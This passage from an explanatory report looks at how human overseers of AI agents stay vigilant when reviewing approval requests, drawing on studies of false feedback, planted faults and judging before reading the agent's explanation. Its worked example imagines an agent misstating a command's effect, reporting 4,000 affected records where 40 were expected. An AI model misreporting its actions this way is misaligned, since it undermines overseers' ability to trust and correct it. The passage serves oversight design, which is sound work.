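Feedback can also be deliberately false. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers falsely told people that they had missed targets, and this made them more willing to report one. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* also supports both this method and increasing people's own interest in the task. But an overseer who discovered the lie would have good reason to distrust the company's genuine feedback too.

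Several simpler remedies have worked less well. According to Becker and colleagues, showing people which parts of an image they hadn't looked at didn't help them find rare targets. Filming people improved their detection overall, but they still did worse when targets were rare. Making them wait before answering didn't remove the problem either, so a compulsory pause before each approval may achieve little.

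### Practice and judging first

Mitchell and colleagues suggest regular work without AI and judging before seeing the agent's view, but they don't report how much these practices improve the detection of harmful requests. They mention early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI.

An overseer reviewing an approval request can't judge the command before seeing it, but they could read it without the agent's explanation and write down how many records it should affect. If they expect 40 and the agent reports 4,000, they have a reason to investigate. The company could also use these notes to count how often the overseer disagreed with the agent before reading its argument, and how often they then gave way.

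The experiments on bursts and scattered targets used letters, luggage and medical images. They are only indirect evidence about AI agents, because looking for a gun in a picture is quite different from working out what a command will do. With agents, Anthropic used its seeded test to measure people's attention but didn't try to restore it, and the experiment on permission policies showed no sign that a shorter list of requests helped.

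A company with ten overseers could run its own test of the scattered method. It would give five of them, chosen at random, extra planted faults with feedback. All ten would also get one planted fault a day without feedback, and the company would compare the two groups on these faults alone. If the method raised the catch rate from 60% to 75%, the company would need about 150 of these faults per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. That would take 30 working days, or somewhat longer if the overseers differ greatly in skill.
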